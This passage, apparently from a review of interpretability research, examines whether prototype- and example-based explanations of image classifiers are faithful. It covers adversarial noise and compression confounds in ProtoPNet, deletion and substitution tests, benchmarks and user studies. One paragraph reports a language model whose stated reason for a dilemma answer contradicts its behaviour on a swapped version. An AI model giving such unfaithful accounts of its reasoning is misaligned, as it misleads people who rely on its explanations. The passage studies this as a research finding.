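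Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that people can understand such a comparison only if the network's measure of similarity matches human perception. They found that the network can place patches close together when they look different to a person, and far apart when they look alike.

In the first experiment, they took a correctly classified bird photograph and a prototype that the network had matched to a sensible place, such as the head. They calculated noise that would raise the prototype's similarity somewhere else and lower it in the original place. The noise could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a person could not see the difference. In one example, the network then matched a head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had received before. The network still classified the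 noisy photographs in these examples correctly.

To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 correctly classified photographs and the five highest-scoring prototypes in each. They could move at least one of the five prototypes to another patch in 99.5 per cent of the photographs with one network and 93 per cent with another. Any other patch counted as a success, so some of these matches may look less absurd than a head matched to a stomach.

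This explanation is faithful, because it correctly reports that the network computed a high similarity between the stomach and the stored head and added that score to the logit. But a viewer would be wrong to infer from the picture that a high score means the network has detected a head. Ordinary photographs don't contain calculated noise, and standard image classifiers are also vulnerable to it, so this experiment alone provides little evidence about everyday use.

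In the second, more realistic experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of a random 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files at 20 per cent quality, which leaves faint traces of compression. Such a difference between species could easily arise when a dataset combines photographs from two sources. The researchers trained new networks on the altered dataset and tested them with and without the compression.

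| Base network | Accuracy without any compressed images (per cent) | Same species compressed in training and test | Compressed in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

Compression in the training images raised accuracy as long as the test images had it too, presumably because a network that detects compression can rule out half the species. When the test images lacked it, accuracy fell by more than 30 points, so the networks relied heavily on compression traces that people can hardly see. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression from a test photograph, the top prototype's score dropped sharply, and other prototypes often ranked first instead.

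None of this was visible in the explanations. For a compressed photograph, they showed a bird's head next to the head of another bird of the same species, which seems reasonable. In the smudge example, the odd selection of digits would make a viewer suspicious, but ProtoPNet draws each prototype from the class it represents, so its examples look right even when the match depends on something else.

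Hoffmann and colleagues tried to fix each problem. Adversarial training, which adds calculated noise to the training images, reduced the success rate of their attack from 99.5 to 34 per cent for ResNet-18 and from 93 to 27 per cent for ResNet-34. But it also lowered accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 points, to 56 and 59 per cent, which is too large a loss for most uses.

To fix the compression problem, they compressed a random half of the training images regardless of species, so that compression no longer indicated the species. Accuracy was then almost the same for compressed and uncompressed photographs, at between 75 and 78 per cent, and the prototype scores became much less erratic, though not completely stable. Two of the three networks lost no noticeable accuracy on ordinary photographs compared with normal training. This is a good repair for compression, but it requires someone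 to suspect the confound first.

PIPNet applies the same idea more widely by training on altered versions of the same patch. Schlinge and colleagues made slight, simultaneous changes to the brightness, contrast, colour, sharpness and compression of test images. The locations and scores of PIPNet's prototypes changed less than those of the other two networks, as expected, because PIPNet had learned to ignore such changes. ProtoPNet was more sensitive on photographs of ten kinds of animals than on birds and cars. Schlinge and colleagues suspect that it relies on simpler features when the classes are easier to tell apart.

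Other researchers have tried to make the meaning of a match clearer. Elhadri and colleagues describe an approach that shows several training patches for each prototype instead of one. If a prototype's patches are a red head, a red wing and a red flower, a viewer can guess that the match is based on colour but can't be sure. Another network, LucidPPN, separates colour from the other features, so a viewer can tell whether a match is based on colour, but it leaves shape and texture mixed together.

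Changing one property at a time is a more direct test. If a head scores 6 in colour and 2 in grey, the match depends largely on colour, whereas if it still scores 6, colour played little part. The test requires just one more run of the network, but it works only for properties that someone can alter separately. The user must also think of the right property to change, which for the compressed bird images was the compression.

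### Where the score comes from

The explanation also marks a region of the new image. To find it, Chen and colleagues enlarge the grid of 49 similarity scores to the size of the image and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the highest 5 per cent of values. They mark the stored part in the training image the same way.

This assumes that each patch depends only on the pixels at its own place in the grid, an area of about 32 by 32, but convolutional layers mix neighbouring areas. With 3 by 3 filters, each output of the first layer depends on a 3 by 3 area of pixels, and a second such layer extends this to 5 by 5. Layers that shrink the grid widen the area faster. In a deep network, a patch in the middle of the grid can depend on most of the photograph.

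The rectangle doesn't show how much of the image the score depended on, and its sharp edges can make the match look more specific than it is. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 5 per cent is about 2,500 pixels, or a square of 50 by 50. The rule sets this minimum for every prototype, so the same small rectangle could appear around a bird's head whether the score depended on the head alone or on the whole scene.

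The usual test for such *spatial misalignment* is to alter the pixels outside the rectangle and leave those inside unchanged. If the rectangle contains everything that matters, the score should stay the same. Schlinge and colleagues use two measures from Sacha and colleagues. With *s* and *s*′ as the scores before and after the change, and *b* and *b*′ as the rectangles, these are

change in score = |*s* − *s*′| / *s*,  shift of region = 1 − |*b* ∩ *b*′| / |*b* ∪ *b*′|.

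The second measure is the fraction of the total area covered by the two rectangles that lies in only one of them. If noise in the background lowers a score from 4 to 3, the first measure is 0.25, so a quarter of the score depended on pixels that the explanation did not mark. If a 50-by-50-pixel rectangle also moves 25 pixels to the side, 2,500 of the 3,750 pixels covered lie in only one rectangle, so the second measure is 0.67. Schlinge and colleagues added further measures, including how far the best-matching patch moves within the grid.

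They added weak random noise to the bird photographs outside the marked region, using the five highest-scoring prototypes for each image. To mark the regions, they replaced ProtoPNet's original method with *prototypical relevance propagation* (PRP), which traces a similarity score back through the layers to the pixels that contributed to it. PRP is itself one of the proposed repairs, because it accounts for how the layers mix information instead of assuming that each patch stays in its place.

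The regions were most reliable for PIPNet and least reliable for ProtoPool. ProtoPNet came second, but its best-matching patches moved around more, which suggests that its prototypes depend on wider areas than PRP marked. Even an improved way of drawing the region therefore leaves out part of what determines the score. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that such methods work best when the network's latent features are well separated. This is plausible, but three networks are too few to establish it.

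A large change in score in this test proves that pixels outside the region matter. A small change under weak noise is inconclusive, because the sky, the branches and the rest of the bird are still clearly recognisable. A stronger check would replace everything outside the region with the background of another photograph. If the score stays about the same across many backgrounds, the region probably contains what the prototype responds to.

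A more thorough repair would limit the layers before the prototypes so that each patch can depend only on a small, known area. The rectangle would then be exact by construction, like the sum. But the network would lose some context, which matters because a small patch of brown feathers could belong to dozens of species.

### Deleting a prototype that learned the wrong thing

Because the sum is exact, a user can also correct a prototype network. Suppose a ProtoPNet for digits has learned the grey smudge in the corner as a prototype for "9". For a smudged 4, this prototype adds 4 to the logit for "9" and the other "9" prototypes add 2, for a total of 6. The "4" prototypes add only 5 to the logit for "4", so the network outputs "9". Deleting the smudge prototype lowers the logit for "9" to 2, and the network outputs "4". The user doesn't need to retrain the network, and can calculate the effect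 on every other image just as easily.

According to Elhadri and colleagues, early networks of this kind often learned prototypes that showed the background because of biases in the training data. They describe later work in which people inspected the prototypes of a trained network and removed the confounded ones. In another approach, people rate prototypes, and a reward model trained on these ratings determines which ones to reweight, replace or retrain.

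Chen and colleagues had already proposed an automatic version. For each prototype, they look at the most similar training patches. They remove the prototype if these patches come from many classes, because such a prototype usually shows background. When Schlinge and colleagues tried this on the bird photographs, it removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes but hardly changed how much of the marked regions lay in the background. Accuracy fell from 70.2 to 69.1 per cent. They take the drop as evidence that the removed prototypes played a significant part in the decisions, but it is smaller than the variation between their training runs.

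Removing prototypes by hand depends on people being able to recognise what each one represents. Elhadri and colleagues warn that this fails when one prototype represents several things at once, which seems to be common. Schlinge and colleagues used labelled bird parts to check whether each prototype matched the same part across the test images, and all three networks did poorly. A prototype that matches a beak in one photograph and a branch in the next is hard to judge, and deleting it removes the match to the beak as well as the match to the branch.

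The confound must also occupy its own part of the image. The smudge does, so the network can store it as a separate prototype. JPEG compression affects the whole photograph, so every prototype from a compressed species may contain some of it, and no single prototype isolates it. A person looking through those 1,000 prototypes would see heads, wings and feet, and have no reason to remove any of them.

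A prototype that appears to show background may still depend on the object, as the "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2 depended on the animal. ProtoPNet's patches draw on wide areas of the image, so a prototype located in the sky next to a bird could carry information about the bird, and deleting it as a confound might remove valid evidence. To test what the prototype depends on, one can swap the sky and keep the bird, then hide the bird and keep the sky, and see which change lowers the prototype's score.

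## How can faithfulness be tested?

Each kind of claim needs a different test. Measuring the residual can refute a geometric claim, rerunning the model without the cases can refute a computational claim, and retraining without them can refute a causal claim. For example, replacing the sky behind a bird can show that a prototype depends on the bird, but not whether the photograph that supplied the prototype affected training.

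Fitted mixtures usually need to describe the part of the representation on which the decision depends, a claim that falls between a geometric and a computational one. Substitution and deletion tests can refute this. But passing these tests doesn't establish the computational claim, because a SimplEx mixture might reproduce every decision of a network that doesn't use the corpus to make them.

### Replacing the representation with its reconstruction

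A substitution test replaces an input's latent representation at a chosen layer with its reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the decision changes. If it does, the reconstruction has left out information that the decision depended on. At the last layer, a residual smaller than the distance to the decision boundary guarantees the same decision. Substitution is more useful when the residual is too large for this guarantee, and at earlier layers, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

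A good average fit cannot replace the test, because a reconstruction can fit well on average and still change individual decisions. Suppose a network gives an untidy 9 a logit of 2.1 for "9" and 2.0 for "4". If the reconstruction lowers the logit for "9" by 0.15, to 1.95, the decision changes to "4". Yet if the logits have a standard deviation of 2 across the test set, an error of 0.15 in every logit still gives an *R*² of 1 − 0.15²/2², or about 0.994. The same error would not change the decision for an image with a margin of ten logits. Small errors like this change only narrow decisions, which are also the ones people are most likely to want explained.

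A substitution test should report both changed decisions and changes in probability, because the size of a probability change doesn't show whether the decision changed. If "9" and "4" are the only classes, the probability of "9" falls from 52.5 to 48.8 per cent, which changes the decision to "4". In another case, it might fall from 99 to 60 per cent without changing the decision.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *FACE* on non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes each representation as a weighted sum of learned concept vectors. The weights can't be negative but need not add up to one, so the sums need not be convex combinations. The researchers used only images that the network ResNet-34 had classified correctly, so any errors had to come from the reconstruction. Given reconstructions built from the concepts of an existing method, CRAFT, the network recognised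 only 40 per cent of the photographs of trains.

They also compared CRAFT with ICE, another existing method, and with their own method, FACE. The last column of the table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the new probabilities, which is zero if the two are identical. The figures are for ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Squared error of the reconstruction | Divergence of the probabilities |
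|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 |

The method with the best fit changed the predictions most. FACE has an advantage in the last column because it minimises this divergence as well as the reconstruction error. ICE and CRAFT minimise only the error, yet the one with the better fit still changed the predictions more. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that a small reconstruction error does not limit how much the predictions change. That is too strong for a fixed linear head, whose operator norm limits how much it can amplify an error, though this limit may be too loose to be useful.

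FACE kept every decision in its test, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness because FACE extracts concepts for one class at a time. With a linear head, the average of all representations that the network classifies as "rabbit" is also classified as "rabbit". Replacing each of those representations with this average would therefore keep every decision. Archetypes fitted only to correctly classified rabbits would pass automatically for the same reason. A fair test of archetypes has to fit them to several classes together or compare the logits as well.

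Wedenborg and colleagues came close to a substitution test when they placed ten archetypes between a frozen vision transformer and a newly trained classifier. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.46 per cent with the archetypes and 94.47 per cent without them, so ten archetypes can evidently preserve what is needed to separate ten classes. But the classifier was trained with the archetypes in place, and equal accuracy doesn't guarantee the same decisions.

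### Removing one component

A deletion test removes one component of an explanation and measures how the output changes. If removing a component rated important changes the output no more than removing one rated unimportant, the explanation's importance ratings are wrong.

Bhusal and colleagues removed concepts from the representation in order of their supposed importance and recorded how fast accuracy fell. The score is the area above the accuracy curve, so a score near one means accuracy collapsed almost immediately. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, FACE scored 0.89, CRAFT 0.75 and ICE 0.48. They also ran the test in reverse, adding concepts to a blank representation with the most important first.

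FACE's deletion score was only 0.64 on photographs of faces sorted into four classes, such as "blond hair" and "wearing hat". The researchers suggest that such decisions have simpler boundaries and rely on fewer features. The small number of classes may also explain part of the difference from ImageNet. With nothing left in the representation, the head always outputs the same class, which is correct for a quarter of the images if the four classes are equally common, while accuracy on ImageNet can fall much closer to zero.

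The blank representation also shows the main weakness of deletion. The network was not trained on blank representations, so its output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because a particular concept is missing. Deleting pixels carries the same risk. If we black out a bird's head in a photograph, the score may fall because the head is missing or because the black patch itself affects the output. The risk is lower when we black out a smudge in the corner of a handwritten digit, since this leaves an ordinary digit on a black background.

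With archetypes, rescaling the remaining weights reduces this risk. Suppose a case at (10, 2) lies halfway between two archetypes, (10, 0) and (10, 4). Deleting the second archetype without rescaling gives (5, 0), which is far from any mixture of the two. Rescaling gives (10, 0), which is a possible mixture, though there may be no real cases near it. However, rescaling also doubles the weight of the first archetype. If the deleted archetype had a weight of 0.8, the other weights would become five times as large, so the test would measure the combined effect of removing one archetype and strengthening the others. Reducing the weight only from 0.8 to 0.7 would keep the case closer to real data and still show whether the output responds.

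### Three tests for similar examples

Explanations that show only the most similar training example have no mixture to replace. For these, Hanawa and colleagues devised minimal requirements and applied them to 14 relevance measures, which are formulas that score how relevant each training example is to a test case. Nine use distance, cosine similarity or dot product to compare the inputs, the last hidden layer or all hidden layers. The other five compare gradients of the loss. For example, *gradient cosine* is high if training on either case would change the weights in similar directions.

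In the *model randomisation test*, the measure being tested ranks all training examples for a test case, first with the trained network and then with random weights. If the two rankings are strongly correlated, the measure fails, because it seems not to depend on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues originally introduced this test for heatmaps.

The *identical class test* requires the top-ranked training example to belong to the class that the network predicted. For the *identical subclass test*, researchers randomly merge the original classes into two large ones and train a network to tell them apart. The top example must then share the test case's original class. If cats and trucks are in one merged class, the top example for a cat should be another cat rather than a truck. This test counts only cases that the network classified correctly.

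The researchers used two image datasets, two text datasets and two tabular datasets. They repeated every test ten times with newly trained models and 500 test cases. The last two columns show the average share of cases that passed.

| Measure | What it compares | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance | Last layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
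| Distance | All layers | Failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Cosine | Inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine | Last layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine | All layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product | Inputs | Failed | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Dot product | Last layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Dot product | All layers | Failed | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Influence functions | Gradients | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
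| Relative influence | Gradients | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | Gradients | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Gradient dot product | Gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | Gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues call the first test a check of faithfulness and the other two checks of plausibility. The table shows that a measure can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Distance over all layers returned an example of the right class 85 per cent of the time but failed the randomisation test. Influence functions passed the randomisation test but did poorly at returning examples of the right class. Gradient cosine was the only measure to do well on all three tests, so the researchers recommend it.

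Measures can fail the first test for different reasons. Those that compare only the inputs fail by definition. The other four failed because their rankings correlated above 0.7 on MNIST and on a table of vehicle measurements, although the correlations were close to zero on CIFAR-10. Layers with random weights still tend to place similar inputs near each other. If a trained digit network also places digits that look alike near each other, the two rankings will agree because the two latent spaces are alike. A measure can therefore fail the test even when it correctly describes the trained network's geometry.

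Passing is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that used the network's weights only to shuffle the training examples would pass, since different weights would give an unrelated order.

### When the right example has the wrong class

Influence functions scored badly on class matching because a few training examples had very large gradients. The measure behaves like a dot product, which multiplies the lengths of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. If the test case's gradient has length 1, a training example with length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9. One with length 20 and a cosine of 0.05 scores 1.0 and ranks higher, although it is barely related. Hanawa and colleagues found that the same few training images ranked first for many test images, whatever the test image's class. Gradient cosine divides out the lengths, so a large gradient no longer raises an example's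 score.

An example ranked first for nearly every case explains any particular case poorly. But showing an example from another class isn't always a mistake. In a classifier with one weight, training could set the weight to the sum of the training examples' latent numbers, each multiplied by 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The classifier multiplies this weight by a new case's latent number and answers "cat" if the result is positive. Suppose it trains on an unusual cat with latent number −0.5 and a dog with latent number −3. The weight is −0.5 + 3 = 2.5, so a new case with latent number 1 gets the answer "cat" because of the dog example.

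Without the training cat, the weight would be 3 and the answer would still be "cat". Without the dog, the weight would be −0.5 and the answer would change to "dog". The decision depends on the dog because the classifier learned from it that negative numbers mean "dog". The identical class test would therefore fail an explanation that correctly named the dog as the cause and pass one that named the cat.

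It can also give a measure a high score because the measure uses the labels. In logistic regression, gradient cosine is the cosine of the two inputs multiplied by the cosine of the two errors, where an error is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. With two classes, the second factor is 1 if the labels agree and −1 if they don't. The measure uses the predicted class as the test case's label, so its formula already includes class agreement, and a score of 0.996 is therefore not very surprising. Hanawa and colleagues found that the same factor was essential in a deep network.

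The subclass test is more informative here because the measures have no access to the original classes. Gradient cosine still came first, but its score of 0.753 was only slightly higher than the 0.738 for cosine over all layers, and both scores varied by almost 0.2 around their averages. The test can also penalise a faithful explanation, such as using a truck to explain a decision about a cat when the network treats the two alike after their classes have been merged. The researchers checked for this and found that their networks did distinguish the original classes.

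### Birds with removable parts

It is hard to tell whether an explanation is right because people rarely know in advance what a trained network relies on. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) addresses this with computer-generated images of birds from which any part can be cleanly removed. Each bird combines one of 4 beaks, 6 pairs of wings, 4 pairs of feet, 3 pairs of eyes and 9 tails. Of the 2,592 possible combinations, 50 serve as species. The lighting, viewpoint and background objects vary at random. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

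The training set also contains birds with missing parts, such as a beak, so the network is trained on the same kind of image that the test uses. This removes the main weakness of deleting pixels. If a bird's remaining parts fit two species, both count as correct with equal probability.

Hesse and colleagues measured the importance of each part of a bird by redrawing the bird without that part and recording how much the logit of the bird's species fell. They then compared the order of these drops with the explanation's ranking of the parts. For example, an explanation might rank the parts as beak, wings, tail, eyes and feet, while the drops are 4, 5, 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Only the beak and wings are in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.9. The benchmark rescales this to 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 means no correlation.

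Other tests keep only the parts that an explanation marks as important and check that the prediction stays the same, or remove those parts and check that it changes. An explanation that marks every part as important would easily pass both tests, so another score penalises explanations for including parts that had almost no effect on the logit.

In tests of 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, most methods were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. ProtoPNet did poorly on the ranking and on a test of whether explanations for different species point to different parts. In a separate check of 1,000 marked image patches, only 510 included a part that appeared in the matching prototype. About 26 per cent of the patches included no part of a bird, and 18.5 per cent included four or five.

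The 510 matches are evidence about plausibility, because a network could really have matched a yellow beak to a yellow wing, and the display would then be faithful but confusing. The ranking result is more relevant to faithfulness, but it also depends on how one converts a prototype explanation into importance scores for five parts. Hesse and colleagues say there may be no single correct way to do this and advise caution when comparing different kinds of explanation. A list of training images or archetype weights would be even harder to convert into such scores.

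The measured drops are also an imperfect ground truth. Suppose a network recognises a species by its beak or its tail, whichever gives the stronger evidence, and both give equally strong evidence. Removing either part changes nothing because the other remains, so both get an importance of zero, even though the decision depends on at least one of them being present. The researchers acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes a simplified model in which each part acts separately.

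They also acknowledge that the birds leave out many difficulties of real photographs. Because the method needs special training images, it can compare explanation methods but can't check an explanation of a network that a hospital already uses.

### Predicting what the model will do next

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which judges explanations by how well they help predict the model's behaviour, an observer sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question. The observer predicts the model's answer to the second question, first without the explanation and then with it. If *a*₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *a*₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

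(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀).

A rise from 80 to 85 per cent gives 0.25, which means that the explanation prevented a quarter of the errors.

The study tested 18 language models' explanations of their own answers, using other language models as observers. The explanations prevented between 11 and 37 per cent of the observers' prediction errors. However, for 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations, all five observers predicted the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle can't have decided both answers.

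The result depends heavily on which related inputs the tester chooses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used real records that differed from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Changing only one feature can miss interactions between features, and artificial changes can produce patients who make no medical sense. If the related input is too different from the original, the observer needs to know more about the model than the explanation can be expected to contain.

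The approach suits the smudged 4 that a digit network classifies as a 9. Unlike clean nines, other smudged digits could help an observer predict that erasing the smudge will change the answer, provided the observer notices the smudge.

Explanations by example need an extra control. If each example comes with the network's prediction, the observer gets more data on how the network behaves, so even randomly chosen examples might improve the observer's accuracy. The chosen examples should therefore be compared with the same number of random ones, also shown with predictions. The study used a similar control for language models. It replaced each model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer, and found that the model's own explanation helped more.

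### Why the rankings conflict

Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features to show how measures of faithfulness can give conflicting results. The model's score for the input being explained is 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The researchers compare three explanations, each assigning an importance to every feature.

| Importance of the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Loss if only the top two remain (lower is better) | Loss if the top two go (higher is better) |
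|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between a feature's stated importance and the actual loss in score when that feature is removed. The first explanation matches these losses exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But its top two features alone give a score of only 1, so it comes last on the second test, where the second explanation does best. The third does best on the last test. A different explanation therefore does best on each test, even though all the numbers are exact.

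Because the features interact, three similar questions have different answers: how much each feature matters by itself, whether a pair of features is enough to support the score, and whether the score depends on that pair. An explanation's purpose determines which question it should answer.

Shanklin and colleagues illustrate this with the notices in which American lenders must state the main reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the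 listed reasons. If the record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Mixtures of archetypes can produce the same conflict. A case might be exactly 60 per cent one archetype and 40 per cent another, where the archetypes have margins of 5 and 4 logits for the predicted class. Substituting the mixture for the case reproduces the network's margin of 4.6 exactly. Removing the first archetype and rescaling leaves a margin of 4 and the same decision. The mixture describes the case's position correctly, but the decision doesn't need its largest component. This is a failure only if the user took the 60 per cent to mean that the decision depended on that archetype.

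### Tests for an archetype explanation

For archetypes fitted to a trained classifier, the following tests cover the main ways a user might read the weights.

| What the test checks | How to run it | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture describes the input's position | Compare each input's residual with its distance to the decision boundary | Crabbé and colleagues measured the average fit of SimplEx mixtures |
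| The mixture keeps what the decision needs | Substitute it in the unchanged network and count changed decisions across several classes | Wedenborg and colleagues measured accuracy with archetypes in small pretrained classifiers |
| The explanation depends on what the network learned | Refit the archetypes with random weights and compare which inputs get similar mixtures | Hanawa and colleagues tested relevance measures |
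| The decision depends on a particular archetype | Remove it, keep the residual, and compare with a random shift of the same size | Wedenborg and colleagues removed the largest archetype and a random one in polytopal networks |
| The archetype stands for the feature its images suggest | Change that feature in real inputs and track the archetype's weight and the logits | Hesse and colleagues removed parts of birds to test other explanations |
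| The mixture helps predict the network | Compare predictions on related inputs with and without it, using random examples as a control | *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested language models' explanations |

A causal claim would also require retraining, but archetype weights give no reason to make one.

Substitution should be tested before individual archetypes. If substituting the mixture changes the decision, any further analysis of the mixture explains a decision the network didn't make. In Wedenborg and colleagues' tests on small pretrained classifiers, substituting ten archetypes cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 93.5 to 54 per cent. Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of decisions that change, so at least 39 per cent of the decisions changed. The share could be higher, because decisions can change without affecting accuracy.

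## Do these explanations help people judge a model?

Finding out whether an explanation helps people judge a model takes experiments with people, because an explanation can pass every automated test of faithfulness without helping its reader, and an unfaithful one can still help. Suppose a network labels a photograph "lorikeet", and a program that uses only this label shows three random photographs of lorikeets. The program has no information about how the network chose the label, but a viewer who notices that the bird in the original photograph has different colours can still correctly reject it.

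Many methods show examples only from the predicted class, which can make a wrong prediction look right. If the model names the wrong dog breed, someone who can't tell the two breeds apart will see examples that look like the dog in the photo and may trust the prediction more. An experiment therefore has to measure both how often people accept right predictions and how often they accept wrong ones.

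### Prototypes and wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four explanation methods in *HIVE*, with 950 online participants across 19 studies of 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and ProtoPNet's matches between parts of it and stored prototypes, then decided whether the network's prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that participants couldn't rely on knowledge of birds. Participants accepted 73.2 per cent of the correct predictions, but also 53.6 per cent of the incorrect ones. With equal numbers of each, they would be right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. With GradCAM, which makes heatmaps of the image regions that contributed to a prediction, the figure would be about 53 per cent.

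In a second task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes of the same photograph and picked the correct one. They succeeded in 54.5 per cent of cases with ProtoPNet, 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree (a network that arranges prototypes in a decision tree) and 71.2 per cent with GradCAM, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. These figures cover only photographs that the networks classified correctly, so participants could succeed just by identifying the network's prediction. On misclassified photographs, GradCAM users identified the network's prediction in 53.6 per cent of cases but the correct class in only 26.4 per cent. Kim and colleagues do not report this comparison for ProtoPNet.

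Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar each prototype looked to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's similarity scores was only 0.06. The ProtoPNet result is less clear. The rank correlations in the two tasks were −0.25 and −0.52, neither significant, and the researchers conclude that human and model similarity differ. However, they say they found no "significant negative correlation", so a negative value presumably meant agreement, as it would if they ranked the most similar prototype as 1. Their significance levels are also consistent with a sample of only ten values, too few to detect anything but a strong correlation. The ProtoPNet figures therefore don't establish a gap between human and model similarity, though the earlier experiments with noise and compression showed that one can exist.

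*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, which is not how such networks classify an image. The objection has some merit, because ProtoPNet's decision is a weighted sum of scores that the pictures don't show. But participants who saw all the scores and weights could have calculated the network's decision and still not known whether it was right.

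A later method did no better at exposing errors. *EPIC* (2025) rewrites a trained network's last latent representation, without changing its predictions, so that each number in it responds to a different visual feature, and illustrates each number with training images. On FunnyBirds, the benchmark of birds with removable parts, the method equalled the best result for its type of network. *EPIC* also tested 60 people per dataset. On real bird photographs, they accepted 61.1 per cent of the right predictions and 70.6 per cent of the wrong ones, slightly worse than if they had guessed. Good results on an automated benchmark evidently don't ensure that people can spot errors.

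In another test, participants saw explanations for the network's two highest-scoring classes and guessed which class it had chosen. They were right 55 per cent of the time on birds and 56.8 per cent on ImageNet. *EPIC* concludes that its explanations improve understanding beyond chance. The results are statistically significant, but they are only five to seven points better than chance.

### What neighbours add to a confidence score

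Neither HIVE nor *EPIC* shows that explanations caused people to accept wrong predictions, because neither included a comparison group that saw only the prediction. Kim and colleagues left out such a group because the species names were hidden, so its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) did include this comparison in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Their 320 non-expert participants saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence score, and decided whether to accept the label. Some groups also saw a heatmap, and another group saw the three training images of the predicted class nearest to the photograph in latent space. One experiment used everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the other used dog breeds.

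On ImageNet, people shown neighbours judged 76.1 per cent of the labels correctly, against 72.6 per cent with GradCAM and 72.4 per cent with only the confidence score. The advantage over GradCAM was significant, but the advantage over the score alone looks borderline, given how much individual results varied. On dog images, neighbours significantly reduced accuracy, from 61.7 to 57.2 per cent. These totals include images with calculated noise that made the network fail. The table covers only ordinary photographs and also includes the other two studies.

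| Study | What people saw | Right predictions accepted (per cent) | Wrong predictions accepted (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2 | 53.6 |
| *EPIC* | Training images for visual features, birds | 61.1 | 70.6 |
| *EPIC* | The same, ImageNet | 63.7 | 55.3 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Confidence only, ImageNet | 85.6 | 39.2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Confidence and neighbours, ImageNet | 89.3 | 36.7 |
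| Nguyen and colleagues | Confidence only, dogs | 75.1 | 58.3 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Confidence and neighbours, dogs | 79.6 | 67.0 |

On ImageNet, seeing neighbours led people to accept more right labels and fewer wrong ones. On dog images, it raised acceptance of right labels by 4.4 points and of wrong labels by 8.7. The dog result is the clearest evidence that examples can create misplaced trust.

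The difference probably depends on whether viewers can see the mistake. When the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. But a wrongly labelled dog often came with neighbours of an almost identical breed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found a similar effect in a maze task. People relied less on the AI's wrong answers when the explanation highlighted where its route crossed a wall.

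More trust can still raise overall accuracy if the model is usually right. The test used equal numbers of right and wrong labels at each level of difficulty. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the dog results to match how often each kind of photograph occurs in the full dataset, people with neighbours reached 82.9 per cent accuracy. They did better than people with only the confidence score, and better than a rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50 per cent, which reached 81.1 per cent. Most of the gain came from easy photographs with right labels, of which people accepted 97.5 per cent with neighbours and 86.7 per cent without. People with neighbours still caught fewer errors than people without them at every level of difficulty. For a doctor, missing a few errors could matter more than accepting many correct predictions more readily.

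The comparison also understates how much examples in general can help. Before each question, every participant saw a definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it. Even the group given only a confidence score had seen examples, so the experiment measured what the *nearest* examples added.

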